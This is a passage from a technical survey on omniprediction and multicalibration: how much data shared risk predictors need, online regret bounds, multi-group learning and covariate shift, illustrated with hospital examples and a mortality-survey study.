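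2. Fit the link by isotonic regression of the outcomes on the scores.
3. Compute the errors of the resulting probabilities and move w a small step in the direction that reduces them, which is the average of x times the error. If w has become longer than a fixed limit, shrink it back.
4. Repeat about 1/ε² times and keep every model along the way.

The guarantee holds for the collection of models, and no single model is sure to be good for every user. A user with a given loss therefore turns each model's probability into an action and averages the actions. Because the losses are convex, the loss of the average action is no higher than the average loss of the individual actions. At ε = 0.05, each patient needs around 400 scores, one from each model. Ignoring constants, training on n records with d features takes (nd + n·log²n)/ε² steps, or about a billion for 10,000 records with 100 features,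 which is little work for a modern computer.

Hu and colleagues asked whether one score could replace the whole collection. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues proved that it can for yes-or-no outcomes in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (November 2026). There is always a single weighted sum with a non-decreasing link that does at least as well, for every loss in the family, as the best linear score for that loss, even if the outcomes don't follow a single-index model. With K possible outcomes and d features, min(d, K − 1) scores are enough, and in the worst case using fewer leaves some user with a higher loss.

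The new theorem is consistent with the example with two measurements, in which the doctor and the planner needed different directions, because it uses a different benchmark. In that example, the rival was a linear rule that treated everyone on one side of a boundary. In the theorem, the rival's action is the weighted sum itself, for instance the log-odds in logistic regression. Such rivals are easier to match than rules with a sharp cut-off, against which a single score still fails.

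The theorem shows that a good score exists when the true distribution is known. Bateni and colleagues also give a method that learns one from a finite sample. But the method searches through a finite set of candidates, and they don't claim that it runs in polynomial time in general.

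## How much more data does a shared predictor need?

Researchers took several years to reduce the data needed for a shared predictor to the lossless rate of about 1/ε² records. The table shows the main steps and what each method would need at ε = 0.05, assuming patients are drawn independently from one population. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the complexity of H, so the last column is only useful for comparing the methods. A fixed predictor, unlike a randomised one, always gives the same record the same probability.

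| Source | Method | Predictor | Records | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalan and colleagues (2023) | Repairs, with full calibration | Fixed | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 trillion |
| Okoroafor and colleagues | Repairs, with threshold calibration | Fixed | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Game that reuses records | Fixed | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Okoroafor and colleagues | Game with a new record in each round | Randomised | 1/ε² | 400 |
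| Gibbs and Tibshirani | Merging specialised rules, for proper losses only | Fixed | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Noarov and Roth | Game, then fixing the coin flips | Fixed | 1/ε² | 400 |

Ten trillion is more than a thousand times the number of people alive, so a hospital could never rely on the 2023 method's guarantee. The method may still be useful, because the guarantee covers the worst case, and the method did well on synthetic data with far fewer cases.

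Okoroafor and colleagues reduced the number of records needed from 1/ε¹⁰ to 1/ε⁴ by changing only the calibration check in the repair method. They showed that about 1/ε² records are enough to check threshold calibration, however many different values the predictor outputs. The method makes at most about 1/ε² repairs and uses a fresh batch of 1/ε² records for each, so the total is 1/ε⁴. Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced this by a further factor of 1/ε with techniques from adaptive data analysis, which studies how to reuse the same data for many successive questions without overfitting. The randomised game uses each record for one small update, and its average error after n rounds is about 1/√n.

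The table also leaves out computation time. The 1/ε² method of Okoroafor and colleagues takes time proportional to the number of rules in H, which can be extremely large. Their faster version only calls a standard training routine, but its guarantee needs about 1/ε⁴ records because its tests can be averages of about 1/ε² thresholded rules, which multiplies the complexity of the class by up to the same factor. They left open whether every efficient method needs this extra data for losses of bounded variation. For proper losses, the merging method of Gibbs and Tibshirani avoids it by using the training routine only to fit the specialised rules.

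### Why full calibration costs more

Suppose a predictor outputs 100 different values and a hospital has 10,000 records, so each pool contains 100 patients. The observed event rate in a pool is typically off by up to about 0.05. Full calibration adds up the sizes of the pools' errors, weighted by each pool's share of patients, so the total has noise of about the same size. Under threshold calibration, the errors of different pools largely cancel, so the noise in the total error below any threshold is at most about 0.005.

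The hospital could use fewer values, which would make the pools larger. With K values and n records, the noise in each pool is about √(K/n), but rounding the predictions to K values adds an error of about 1/K. The two are equal when K is about n^(1/3), which gives an error of about n^(−1/3). So this approach needs about 1/ε³ records to reach an error of ε.

Calibration alone takes few records, because giving everyone the average risk is enough, and estimating an average to within ε takes about 1/ε² records. Combining calibration with conditions that force the predictions to vary takes more. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved this for a very simple case, in which the record is a single number x and the only multiaccuracy test is x itself. No method for learning a predictor from n records can guarantee that the larger of the calibration error and the multiaccuracy error falls faster than n^(−2/5).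 Getting both errors down to ε therefore takes at least about 1/ε^2.5 records, or 1,800 at ε = 0.05.

The best method Gibbs and Tibshirani found for achieving both has an error of n^(−1/3), which leaves a gap between 1/ε^2.5 and 1/ε³ in the number of samples needed. Their lower bound also covers only fixed predictors.

For multicalibration, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) closed the gap, and the answer is 1/ε³ up to logarithmic factors, even for randomised predictors. The proof of the lower bound uses about m = 1/ε equally common records, numbered from 1 to m, whose risks rise with their number like an uneven staircase. The hospital doesn't know which staircase is the true one. A small collection of groups is chosen so that combinations of them can approximate any rule of the form "record number at most i". The argument then has three steps:

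1. Take a pool with prediction v. Because the risks rise with the record number, v is too high for all the records up to some number and too low for the rest. A rule that separates the two parts would expose every error in the pool, and combinations of the groups can approximate that rule. So a predictor that is multicalibrated for the groups must be close to p*.
2. Any two staircases in the family differ by at least about 1/m on average. A predictor that is close enough to p* therefore reveals which staircase is true.
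3. The number of staircases grows exponentially with m, and a single patient's outcome provides only about 1/m² units of information for telling two of them apart. Finding the true one takes about m divided by 1/m², or m³, patients.

At ε = 0.05 there are 20 different records, and the hospital has to learn the risk for each one to within about 0.05. This takes about 400 patients per record, or about 8,000 in total. An omnipredictor doesn't have to get the risk right for each record, so it needs only about 400 patients in total.

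A shared predictor needs extra data only if the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, although very slow growth is enough. With three fixed groups, there are at most eight combinations of group membership, and the hospital can predict the event rate in each one. This takes about 1/ε² records.

### Fixing the coin flips

Randomised predictors are hard to audit because rerunning the model may give a different result. Tossing the coins once for each possible record and keeping the results avoids this problem, but a small example from Noarov and Roth shows how it can go wrong. Half of the patients have record x₁ and never have the event, and the other half have record x₂ and always have it. For x₁, a randomised predictor predicts 1/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise predicts 2/3. For x₂, it predicts 2/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise predicts 1/3.

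This predictor is perfectly calibrated. A third of all patients have x₁ and the prediction 1/3, while a sixth have x₂ and the prediction 1/3, so the event rate in that pool is 1/3. By symmetry it is 2/3 in the other pool. The doctor's average loss is 1/6. If the hospital tosses each coin once and keeps the result, there are four possibilities:

| Prediction for x₁ | Prediction for x₂ | Chance | Calibration error | Doctor's loss |
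|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

None of the four is calibrated. The doctor's loss still averages 1/6 over the tosses, but the hospital gets only one result, and the doctor has a one-in-nine chance of treating exactly the wrong patients.

The problem comes from records that many patients share. If no two patients have the same record, each toss affects only one patient and the effects average out. If a record is very common, the hospital can estimate its risk directly, without a coin. This suggests estimating risk directly for common records and tossing coins for rare ones.

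Some records are too common for a coin toss to be safe but too rare to estimate directly. Suppose the hospital wants multicalibration at ε = 0.05 and has the 8,000 records that this requires in theory. Tossing a coin is safe for records whose share of the population is below about ε³, or 0.000125. Direct estimation needs about 1/ε² = 400 patients with the same record, so the record's share must be at least 0.05. A record with a share of 0.005 falls between these limits and appears only about 40 times. Splitting the records into these two classes works only with about 1/ε⁵ records, or 3.2 million.

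Noarov and Roth replace the split with confidence intervals. They use part of the data to compute an interval for the risk of each record that appears several times. The interval is narrow for common records and runs from 0 to 1 for rare ones. They then run the game that produces the randomised predictor, but allow only predictions inside or very near the interval, and toss the coins once. In the example, both records are common enough to have narrow intervals, one near 0 and the other near 1, so neither can receive a prediction of 1/3 or 2/3.

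This works for records of any frequency because the two sources of trouble offset each other. Suppose a record has a share s of the population and the hospital has N records for computing intervals. The record appears about N·s times, so its interval has a half-width r of about 1/√(N·s). The prediction and the true risk both lie in the interval, so this record can add at most about s·r to the error in any calibration test. The variance that its coin toss adds is therefore about

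s²r² = s²/(N·s) = s/N

Since the shares add up to at most 1, the total variance over all records is at most about 1/N for any distribution of records.

If there are infinitely many possible records, the hospital can't toss a coin for each. Noarov and Roth sort another sample of records, treat the gaps between neighbouring records as cells, and toss one coin per cell. The same procedure works for multicalibration and omniprediction. The fixed predictor needs about 1/ε³ records for multicalibration, compared with about 1/ε⁶ for the best earlier method for fixed predictors. It needs about 1/ε² records for omniprediction, for every family of losses that Okoroafor and colleagues covered.

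### When patients arrive one at a time

Some forecasters have to start predicting before they have a sample. For each patient in turn, they see the record, announce a probability and then learn the outcome. Their performance is usually measured without assuming anything about where the records and outcomes come from, so an opponent could even choose them. A user's regret after T patients is the user's total loss minus the total loss of the rule in H that did best on those patients. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average excess loss per patient shrinks towards zero.

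Okoroafor and colleagues found a forecaster whose regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, for all losses with a bounded rate of change. This matches the best possible regret for a single loss. To extend the result to all bounded proper losses, they also had to assume that the rules in H output only values from a fixed finite list.

Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, proved that this assumption cannot be dropped. Without it, every forecaster has regret of at least T/12 for some proper loss with values between 0 and 1, on some sequence of patients. This is true even if H contains only two rules, one that predicts x and one that predicts x + 1/4, where x is a single measurement.

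The opponent uses a form of binary search. It starts with the interval from 1/3 to 5/12, sets the first patient's measurement to the midpoint, and tosses a fair coin to decide whether the event happens. If the event happens, the opponent keeps the lower half of the interval. Otherwise, it keeps the upper half. It repeats this for each new patient, using the midpoint of the remaining interval as the measurement. After T patients, it picks a number v inside the interval that is left.

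By construction, x is above v for every patient who had the event and below v for every patient who didn't. So a planner with cut-off v who follows the rule x never makes a mistake, and neither does a planner with cut-off v + 1/4 who follows the rule x + 1/4. The forecaster can't satisfy both planners:

- If the prediction is below 1/2, the planner with cut-off v + 1/4 doesn't treat, because v + 1/4 is at least 7/12. The event happens half the time, and each miss costs 1 − (v + 1/4), which is at least 1/3.
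- If the prediction is 1/2 or more, the planner with cut-off v treats, because v is at most 5/12. Half the time this is a false alarm, which costs v, or at least 1/3.

The two planners' expected losses therefore add up to at least 1/6 for every patient. After T patients the total is at least T/6, so the worse-off planner has an expected loss of at least T/12. The forecaster could protect any one planner whose cut-off was known in advance, but the opponent chooses the cut-offs only at the end.

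The construction needs measurements with unlimited precision. After 30 patients, the remaining interval is less than a ten-billionth wide. If the measurement has only three decimal places, the starting interval contains about 80 possible values, and the opponent runs out of new ones after six or seven patients. The finite-list assumption covers this case, and regret depends on the length of the list only through its logarithm. The result therefore matters more for what the theory can guarantee than for a hospital that rounds its data.

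### Smoother losses

The opponent exploits the planners' sudden jump at the cut-off, so one might hope for better results with smoother losses. The relevant condition is mixability. A loss ℓ is β-mixable if, for any random prediction P, there is a single prediction p such that, for both outcomes y,

exp(−β·ℓ(p, y)) ≥ E[exp(−β·ℓ(P, y))]

Mixability means that a forecaster can merge several conflicting predictions into one that does about as well as their weighted average on this exponential scale, whatever the outcome. Log loss is 1-mixable because exp(−ℓ(p, y)) is the probability that the prediction gave to the actual outcome, so the average of the predictions satisfies the condition exactly. Squared loss is 2-mixable. A planner's loss is not mixable for any β. If half of the predictions lead to treating and half to not treating, any single prediction must lead to one or the other, and for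 one of the two outcomes it does worse than the mixture.

If a loss is mixable, regret can stay below a constant however many outcomes there are. Suppose H contains N rules, and the forecaster averages their predictions, weighting each rule in proportion to the probability it has given to all the outcomes so far. The forecaster then gives the whole sequence a probability equal to the average of the N rules' probabilities, which is at least 1/N times the best rule's. Log loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so the regret is at most ln N, or about 7 for a thousand rules, even after a million patients. An algorithm from 2009 achieves constant regret for any finite list of mixable proper losses at once, as long as the forecaster knows the list in advance.

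Liu and colleagues showed that the best possible regret for a forecaster that has to serve all mixable proper losses is of order T^(1/3), up to logarithms. To prove the lower bound, they divide the sequence into K phases. In each phase the event has a different fixed probability, and one rule in H predicts slightly too high while the other predicts slightly too low. By chance, the event happens a little more often than expected in some phases and a little less often in others. Once the outcomes are known, the opponent picks a loss that is especially sensitive around the probabilities where one of the rules was lucky.

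With a million patients and 100 phases, each phase has 10,000 patients, and chance typically moves the observed rate by about 0.01. In each phase, the lucky rule gains a roughly constant advantage, so the regret is of order K, the number of phases. But the opponent can adjust the loss separately for each phase only if the phases' ranges of probabilities don't overlap, and a hundred ranges with a half-width of about 0.01 already fill the interval from 0 to 1, up to a constant. With more phases, each phase would be shorter and noisier and would need a wider range, so the ranges would overlap. In general, with T patients, K can't be larger than about T^(1/3).

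| Losses the forecaster must serve | Order of regret | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss and log loss | constant | 1 |
| All mixable proper losses | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| All losses with a bounded rate of change | √T | 1,000 |
| All bounded proper losses, if rules have finitely many values | √T | 1,000 |
| All bounded proper losses | T | at least 83,000 |

The figures in every row but the last ignore constants, logarithms and the size of H. Liu and colleagues also constructed a single forecaster that achieves the regret in the top three rows simultaneously, and regret of order √T for 0-1 loss. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) had described a forecaster with lower regret for easier losses as the natural next step for omniprediction. That paper studied a simpler problem, in which there are no records and the benchmark is a constant forecast. In that problem,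 regret of order √T is possible for all bounded proper losses without further assumptions.

### Why independent patients are safe

The T/12 result doesn't contradict the 1/ε² rate for independent samples. The opponent has to choose each measurement after seeing the earlier outcomes, which is impossible when patients are independent draws from a population. A hospital can take a sample, sort the patients by their measurement, and consider only cut-offs that lie between neighbouring patients. With 10,000 patients, this leaves about 10,000 cut-offs. New patients come from the same population, so few of them fall into any one gap, and the finite list closely approximates all the other cut-offs. In the binary search, every new patient falls into the same gap, so this approximation fails.

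Learning theory measures the complexity of a class by its VC dimension when samples are independent, and by a sequential counterpart when data arrive in sequence. The class of all cut-offs on a line has a VC dimension of 1, but its sequential counterpart is infinite. This is a problem for the standard way of turning a sequential forecaster into a predictor for independent samples, because the resulting guarantees depend on the sequential measure. Okoroafor and colleagues avoided this by designing a game for an intermediate setting, in which the records are independent draws but the errors y − p(x) may depend on everything that happened earlier. In that setting, the VC dimension determines the rate.

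Real hospitals fall between the two settings. Their patients change over the years, so they aren't independent draws from one population, but nobody chooses the patients' blood pressures to make the forecasts wrong.

### What "lossless" covers

A shared predictor loses nothing only when compared with the worst-case learning rate, which applies to users like the doctor or the planner, whose decisions flip at a cut-off. For other users, a specialised model can learn much faster.

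Suppose the hospital estimates the event rate in one group from 10,000 patients. The estimate will typically be off by about 0.005. The actuary's excess squared loss is the square of this error, or 0.000025, but a planner whose cut-off lies between the estimate and the true rate can have an excess loss as high as 0.005. In general, the actuary's excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the planner's in proportion to 1/√n. A predictor for all proper losses must also work for the planner, so the guarantee for the whole family can't shrink faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 records and a thousand rules in H, the worst-case guarantee is √(ln 1000 / n), or about 0.026, ignoring constants. A model trained only for squared loss can achieve about ln 1000 / n, or 0.0007.

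The general theorem doesn't rule out the actuary doing 40 times worse with the shared predictor, but it doesn't show that this happens. One way to avoid the gap is for the hospital to run the forecaster of Liu and colleagues once through its n records and then, for each new patient, use the forecasting rule from a randomly chosen round. The average excess loss is then at most the regret divided by n, which is of order 1/n for squared loss and log loss, n^(−2/3) for other mixable proper losses, and 1/√n for the doctor. So a shared predictor needs no extra data here, even on the faster scale, if H is finite and the list of losses includes squared loss. The resulting predictor is randomised, though, and the guarantee of Noarov and Roth allows an error of order 1/√n when fixing the coin flips, which is too large to preserve the faster rates.

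*Fast Rates for Swap-Agnostic Learning of Proper Losses* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies the same question with a more demanding benchmark, which may use a different rule from H in each pool but must keep the same loss for all of them. For a single smooth proper loss, the best possible excess loss against this benchmark is of order n^(−2/3), up to logarithms. With K pools, the benchmark can fit noise in each one, which adds about K/n to the excess loss, and rounding predictions to K values adds about 1/K². The two terms are equal when K is about n^(1/3), where each is about n^(−2/3).

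A single predictor can reach the same rate for all convex proper losses with a bounded rate of change as for one smooth loss, up to logarithmic factors. This takes about 1/ε^1.5 records, or 90 at ε = 0.05, compared with 400 for the general guarantee. Extending the family to all bounded proper losses raises the excess loss to order 1/√n, because the family then includes the planners. This is still the same rate as for ordinary omniprediction, although the benchmark is harder to beat.

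Okoroafor makes the improvement by using a term that earlier proofs threw away. For squared loss, if the shared prediction is p and the rule predicts h, the difference between their losses is

(p − y)² − (h − y)² = 2(h − p)(y − p) − (h − p)²

The product (h − p)(y − p) can favour the rule by chance, and conditions like multiaccuracy keep it small. The last term always penalises the rule, in proportion to the square of the gap between h and p. A rule far from the shared prediction can gain a lot from noise but has a large penalty, while a rule close to it can gain little. For a planner, the corresponding penalty is the distance between p and the cut-off, which is zero for patients right at the cut-off, so nothing offsets the noise there.

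The 1/ε² bounds for shared predictors also stay the same when some rule in H makes no errors, whereas the bound for a specialised yes-or-no rule shrinks. All of these rates are for outcomes that either happen or don't. For K possible outcomes, Bateni and colleagues cite a general method that needs about 1/ε^(K+1) records.

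## Can one predictor also serve many populations?

All the guarantees so far are averages over one population, the patients from whom the hospital drew its training records. A guarantee can hold on average even if the predictor does poorly for a subgroup of those patients, and it may not hold at a second hospital whose patients are older or sicker. Solving either problem requires balancing the predictor's errors under extra weights. The subgroup problem is easier because the training records already include those patients.

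In the hospital where half of the patients have a risk of 0.1 and half 0.5, predicting a risk of 0.3 for everyone is a perfect omnipredictor if H contains only "treat everyone" and "treat no one". Now suppose a planner with θ = 0.2 is responsible only for the low-risk half. Acting on the prediction of 0.3, this planner treats all of them, at a loss of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The rule "treat no one" would have a loss of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The shared predictor therefore increases this planner's loss by 0.10, although it has no excess loss on the hospital's patients as a whole.

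### Matching the best rule in every group

Multi-group learning is the problem of finding one yes-or-no rule that, in each group in a family G, makes nearly as few errors as the rule in a class H that is best for that group. Rothblum and Yona introduced the version for independent samples in 2021.

The groups can overlap, so the hospital can't simply train one model per group. Suppose 300 patients are older and don't have diabetes, with a risk of 0.8. Another 300 are younger and have diabetes, with a risk of 0.2, and 100 are older and have diabetes, with a risk of 0.3. If H again contains only "treat everyone" and "treat no one", the doctor's best rule is to treat all 400 older patients but none of the 400 patients with diabetes. The 100 patients in both groups therefore get contradictory recommendations. Because their own event rate is 0.3, the doctor should not treat them. Leaving them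 untreated also reduces the number of wrong decisions in the older group from 130 to 90.

With two groups, the hospital can look up the event rate in the overlap. With 50 groups, patients can fall into up to 2^50 combinations, so a practical method can't examine each one.

Balakrishnan and colleagues combined multi-group learning with omniprediction. A predictor p is a panpredictor for L, G and H, with tolerance ε, if for every loss ℓ in L and every group g in G

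E[ℓ(k_ℓ(p(x)), y) | x in g] ≤ min over h in H of E[ℓ(h(x), y) | x in g] + ε/√P_g

Here P_g is the group's share of the population. The best rule h can vary with the loss and the group, but p must stay the same. If G contains only the whole population, this is the definition of an omnipredictor. If L contains only 0-1 loss, treating whenever p(x) is at least 1/2 solves the multi-group learning problem. As with omniprediction, the Bayes predictor p* always satisfies the definition. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the groups "tasks", but the outcome y is the same for all of them.

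The tolerance grows as the group gets smaller. For ε = 0.01, it is 0.01/√0.25 = 0.02 for a group that makes up 25% of the population, 0.1 for a group that makes up 1%, and 0.32 for a group that makes up 0.1%. A tolerance of 0.32 guarantees little to a doctor whose loss never exceeds 0.5.

The square root comes from sampling noise. Reaching an excess loss of 0.01 takes about 10,000 patients, leaving out constants and the complexity of H. About 100 of them belong to the 1% group, and a specialised model trained on 100 patients has an excess loss of about 1/√100 = 0.1. A looser definition would count the excess loss of patients outside the group as zero and require the average over the whole population to be at most ε. Dividing by the group's share would then give a tolerance of 0.01/0.01 = 1 within the group, which guarantees nothing.

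People who use these methods on medical records also have to leave out the smallest groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* tested multicalibration on groups such as Asian women, allowing a calibration error of 0.01. The main analysis excluded groups with less than 0.1% of the sample to avoid overfitting.

### What a panpredictor has to satisfy

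Balakrishnan and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Every loss has bounded variation, the broadest of the loss conditions described earlier.
- H has a finite VC dimension, or a finite pseudo-dimension (the counterpart for rules with numerical outputs).
- G has a finite VC dimension.

G can still be infinite. For example, the groups "patients older than a", one for each age a, have a VC dimension of 1. But if every set of records counted as a group, one group would consist of exactly the patients whose risk the predictor underestimates, and the predictor would have to be close to p*. The hospital must also be able to tell from a patient's record whether the patient belongs to a group. If the records don't include diabetes, the hospital can't promise anything to users who care about patients with diabetes.

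Under these assumptions, it is enough that the predictor satisfies a stricter form of threshold calibration. For every group g, every rule h in H and all numbers v and w between 0 and 1,

|E[(y − p(x))·1[p(x) ≤ v and h(x) ≤ w] | x in g]| ≤ ε/√P_g

Within each group, the errors must nearly cancel out among patients whose prediction is at most v and for whom the rule outputs at most w. With v = w = 1, this condition covers the whole low-risk half, where the lazy predictor's average error is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. The tolerance there is ε/√0.5, or about 1.4ε, so the predictor fails for any ε below 0.14.

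The proof repeats the loss OI argument, but takes every average within one group. Special cases of the condition cover its two swaps between simulated and real outcomes:

1. Setting w = 1 removes the condition on the rule and leaves threshold calibration within the group, which covers the predictor's swap.
2. Setting v = 1 removes the condition on the prediction and leaves multiaccuracy within the group, for the functions 1[h(x) ≤ w], which covers the rule's swap.

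The proof never uses both conditions together, so a predictor that satisfies the two special cases is a panpredictor. The paper's constants are loose. With them, each swap can add up to 10ε/√P_g, so the excess loss can be 20 times the error tolerance.

The losses don't appear in the condition because the steps stand in for all of them, as they do in omniprediction. The number of tests depends only on the grid of thresholds, the rules and the groups. With 100 values each for v and w, 1,000 rules, 50 groups and two signs for the error, there are a billion tests. The number of records needed grows with the natural logarithm of the number of tests, which is about 21 here. Doubling the number of groups to 100 raises that logarithm by about 3%, and adding a user with a new loss doesn't change it.

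Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that training a separate model for every loss and group would need data in proportion to the number of combinations. This is true if each model gets fresh records, but if the models all reuse the same records, the extra data needed also grows only logarithmically. The hospital would still have hundreds of models whose predictions can conflict, and it would need a new model for each new loss.

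### The cost of small groups

Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that serving infinitely many losses and groups can take no more data than serving one loss and one group, up to logarithmic factors. They treat γ, the share of the smallest group, as a constant, but their full bounds depend on it. The table gives figures for ε = 0.01 and a smallest group of 1%, again leaving out constants, logarithms and the complexity of G and H.

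| Source | Predictor | Records | At ε = 0.01, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Fixed | 1/(ε³γ^1.5) | 1 billion |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Randomised | 1/(ε²γ) | 1 million |
| Noarov and Roth | Fixed | 1/(ε²γ) | 1 million |

Balakrishnan and colleagues asked whether the gap between fixed and randomised predictors was unavoidable. Noarov and Roth showed that it can be avoided by using their method of fixing the coin flips on the group tests. Both papers assume that the learner knows each group's share.

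The remaining factor of 1/γ matters for small groups. A million records include about 10,000 patients from the 1% group, and a specialised model trained on those patients has an excess loss of about 0.01. The panprediction bound for the full million records is 0.1. So for a fixed list of groups the guarantee is lossless as ε shrinks, but for the smallest group it can be weaker than a specialised model's by a factor of 1/√γ, which is 10 here.

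This may be a weakness of the proof. To get the tolerance ε/√P_g, the algorithms divide each group's errors by √P_g, so one patient in the 1% group can contribute up to 10, and the bounds depend on this maximum. But patients outside the group contribute nothing, so the variance of the scaled errors is at most 1 for a group of any size. A proof based on the variance might remove the factor.

Computation is another obstacle. The randomised method keeps a weight for every test, which means a billion weights in the example above. Balakrishnan and colleagues left open how much data a computationally efficient method would need.

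### A new population with a different mix

A second hospital has its patients' records but no outcomes yet, and wants to know how many of them will have the event. Under covariate shift, the two hospitals have different mixes of records, but patients with the same record have the same risk p*(x) at both. Suppose 80% of the second hospital's patients are high-risk, compared with 50% at the first. Its event rate will be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The lazy predictor, which was right on average at the first hospital, gives 0.30.

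Let s(x) be the share of patients with record x at the first hospital, the source, and t(x) the share at the second, the target. Define the weight w(x) = t(x)/s(x). For any function f of the record,

E_target[f(x)] = Σ t(x)·f(x) = Σ s(x)·w(x)·f(x) = E_source[w(x)·f(x)]

Now let f be p* − p, the true risk minus the prediction. The average outcome of patients with record x is p*(x) in both hospitals, so

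E_target[y] − E_target[p(x)] = E_source[w(x)·(y − p(x))]

The left side is the second hospital's error when it averages the predictions over its own patients. The right side is the quantity that multiaccuracy keeps small, with w as the test function. So if p is multiaccurate for w with tolerance α, the estimate for the target is off by at most α, even without any outcomes from the target. In the example, w is 0.4 for low-risk patients and 1.6 for high-risk ones. For the lazy predictor, the right side is 1/2 × 0.4 × (−0.2) + 1/2 × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is the gap between 0.42 and 0.30.

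The standard alternative is propensity score reweighting. An analyst pools records from both hospitals and fits a model, usually a logistic regression, for the probability e(x) that a record comes from the source. If both hospitals contribute the same number of records, each source record gets weight (1 − e(x))/e(x). The analyst then takes the weighted average of the source outcomes. Each target requires a new model, and whoever fits it needs the source records.

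Estimated weights ŵ are never exactly right. Let Δ be the average distance between ŵ(x) and w(x) over the source. The reweighted estimate is off by |E_source[(ŵ(x) − w(x))·y]|, which is at most Δ. If p is multiaccurate for ŵ instead of w, then

E_source[w·(y − p)] = E_source[ŵ·(y − p)] + E_source[(w − ŵ)·(y − p)]

The first term on the right is at most α in size. The second is at most Δ, because no error y − p is larger than 1. So the shared predictor's error is at most α + Δ, nearly the same bound as for reweighting.

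Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) named this property in *Universal adaptability*. A predictor is universally adaptable if its error on every target population is at most the reweighted estimate's error plus a constant β. They proved the guarantee with β = α + Δ, which also follows from the bound above. They call their condition multicalibration, but the theorem needs only multiaccuracy. The hospital has to choose the class of test functions in advance. If the class includes all the weights that a logistic regression could produce, the predictor can serve any target that such a regression describes well.

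A subgroup is the special case where w is 1/P_g inside the group and 0 outside. For a 1% group, the weight is 100, which multiplies the noise in those patients' errors by 100. If a type of patient never appears at the source, no finite weight exists, and neither method can help.

The bound above concerns only the average outcome. To make good decisions at the target, users need threshold calibration and multiaccuracy to hold there. The same identity applies if we multiply the errors by any further function c(x), such as 1[p(x) ≤ v]:

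E_target[c(x)·(y − p(x))] = E_source[w(x)·c(x)·(y − p(x))]

If the source errors are nearly uncorrelated with every product of a weight and a test, the target errors are nearly uncorrelated with every test. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) proved a version of this for multicalibration with approximate weights, and extended the bound on the average to training data from several source populations, each with its own weights.

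### The test on mortality data

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two US health surveys from around the same time. The source, NHANES, had 20,050 adults, and the target, NHIS, had 19,738. They used features such as age, sex, income, smoking and body mass index to estimate the share of adults who died within 15 years. The two survey populations were quite different. People aged 75 or over made up 13.7% of NHANES but 6.8% of NHIS, and the death rate was 27.7% in NHANES and 17.6% in NHIS.

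The researchers trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on NHANES. They then repaired it with a boosting method like the one described earlier, using ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) to search for patterns in the errors. The repair used no NHIS data. The table gives errors in percentage points, and its last column averages the absolute errors reported for twelve subgroups by sex, age and ethnicity.

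| Method | Uses target records to fit | Error, all adults | Average error, 12 subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES average, no correction | no | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| Reweighting, one set of weights | yes | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Reweighting, new weights for each subgroup | yes | not reported | 1.7 |
| Random forest on reweighted data | yes | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Random forest | no | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Random forest with repairs | no | 0.5 | 1.1 |

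The repaired forest had the lowest average error across subgroups, even though three of the other five methods were fitted to the target. But among people aged 18 to 24, of whom 2.2% died, the repaired forest predicted 4.0%, while reweighting was almost exactly right. For people aged 75 or over, the repairs raised the forest's error from 0.5 to 2.2 points.

Kim and colleagues also tested the method on artificial shifts. They estimated how many people had voted in the 2014 US midterm elections from 31,319 online interviews and 20,000 responses from high-quality surveys, and exaggerated the difference between the two samples by increasing amounts. Reweighting stayed nearly unbiased, but its estimates varied widely. The forest repaired with ridge regression had similarly low error, and its estimates varied less. A forest repaired with decision trees did well when a decision tree generated the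 shift, but had considerable error when a logistic regression generated it.

So the repairs must be able to express the shift. Ye and Li found the same in simulations with numerical outcomes, where they measured errors in subgroups and reweighted populations with curved boundaries. Repairs that added constants or linear functions helped little, and decision trees helped much more. They suggest trees as a safer default when the hospital doesn't know which shifts to expect. However, ordinary boosting reached a lower squared loss over the whole population than the repaired predictors did in their simulations.

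### When the risks themselves change

Covariate shift assumes that patients with the same record have the same risk everywhere. If the risk is p*_s(x) at the source and p*_t(x) at the target, the error gains a term:

E_target[y] − E_target[p(x)] = E_source[w(x)·(y − p(x))] + E_target[p*_t(x) − p*_s(x)]

Multiaccuracy controls only the first part. Suppose the second hospital uses a new drug that halves every patient's risk. Its event rate will then be 0.21, but even a perfect model of the first hospital's risks predicts 0.42. Reweighting fails in the same way. The second hospital needs outcomes to detect the problem, because its records look the same with or without the drug. Changing the predicted outcome, for example from readmission to death, is an extreme version of the same problem.

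The assumption is more plausible for the two health surveys because they sampled the same country at about the same time, but it often fails elsewhere. *Beyond reweighting* analysed data from 13 panels of participants that researchers had deliberately recruited from different online and offline populations to study four hypotheses. Adjusting for the mix of participants did not sufficiently explain the differences between the panels.

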